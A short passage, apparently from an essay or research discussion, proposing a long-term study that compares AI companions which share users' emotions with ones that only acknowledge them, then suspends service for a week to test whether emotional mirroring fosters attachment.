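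A planned interruption would be a better test. Researchers could run a long-term comparison of companions that share users' emotions with companions that only acknowledge them, and ask users every week how understood and how close they feel. After several months, they would suspend the service for a week, with other support available. If the users whose companion shared their emotions missed it more, tried harder to get it back and coped worse without it, mirroring would have contributed to something like attachment. If they were only annoyed and called a friend, it would seem doubtful that feeling understood and close leads to such attachment.
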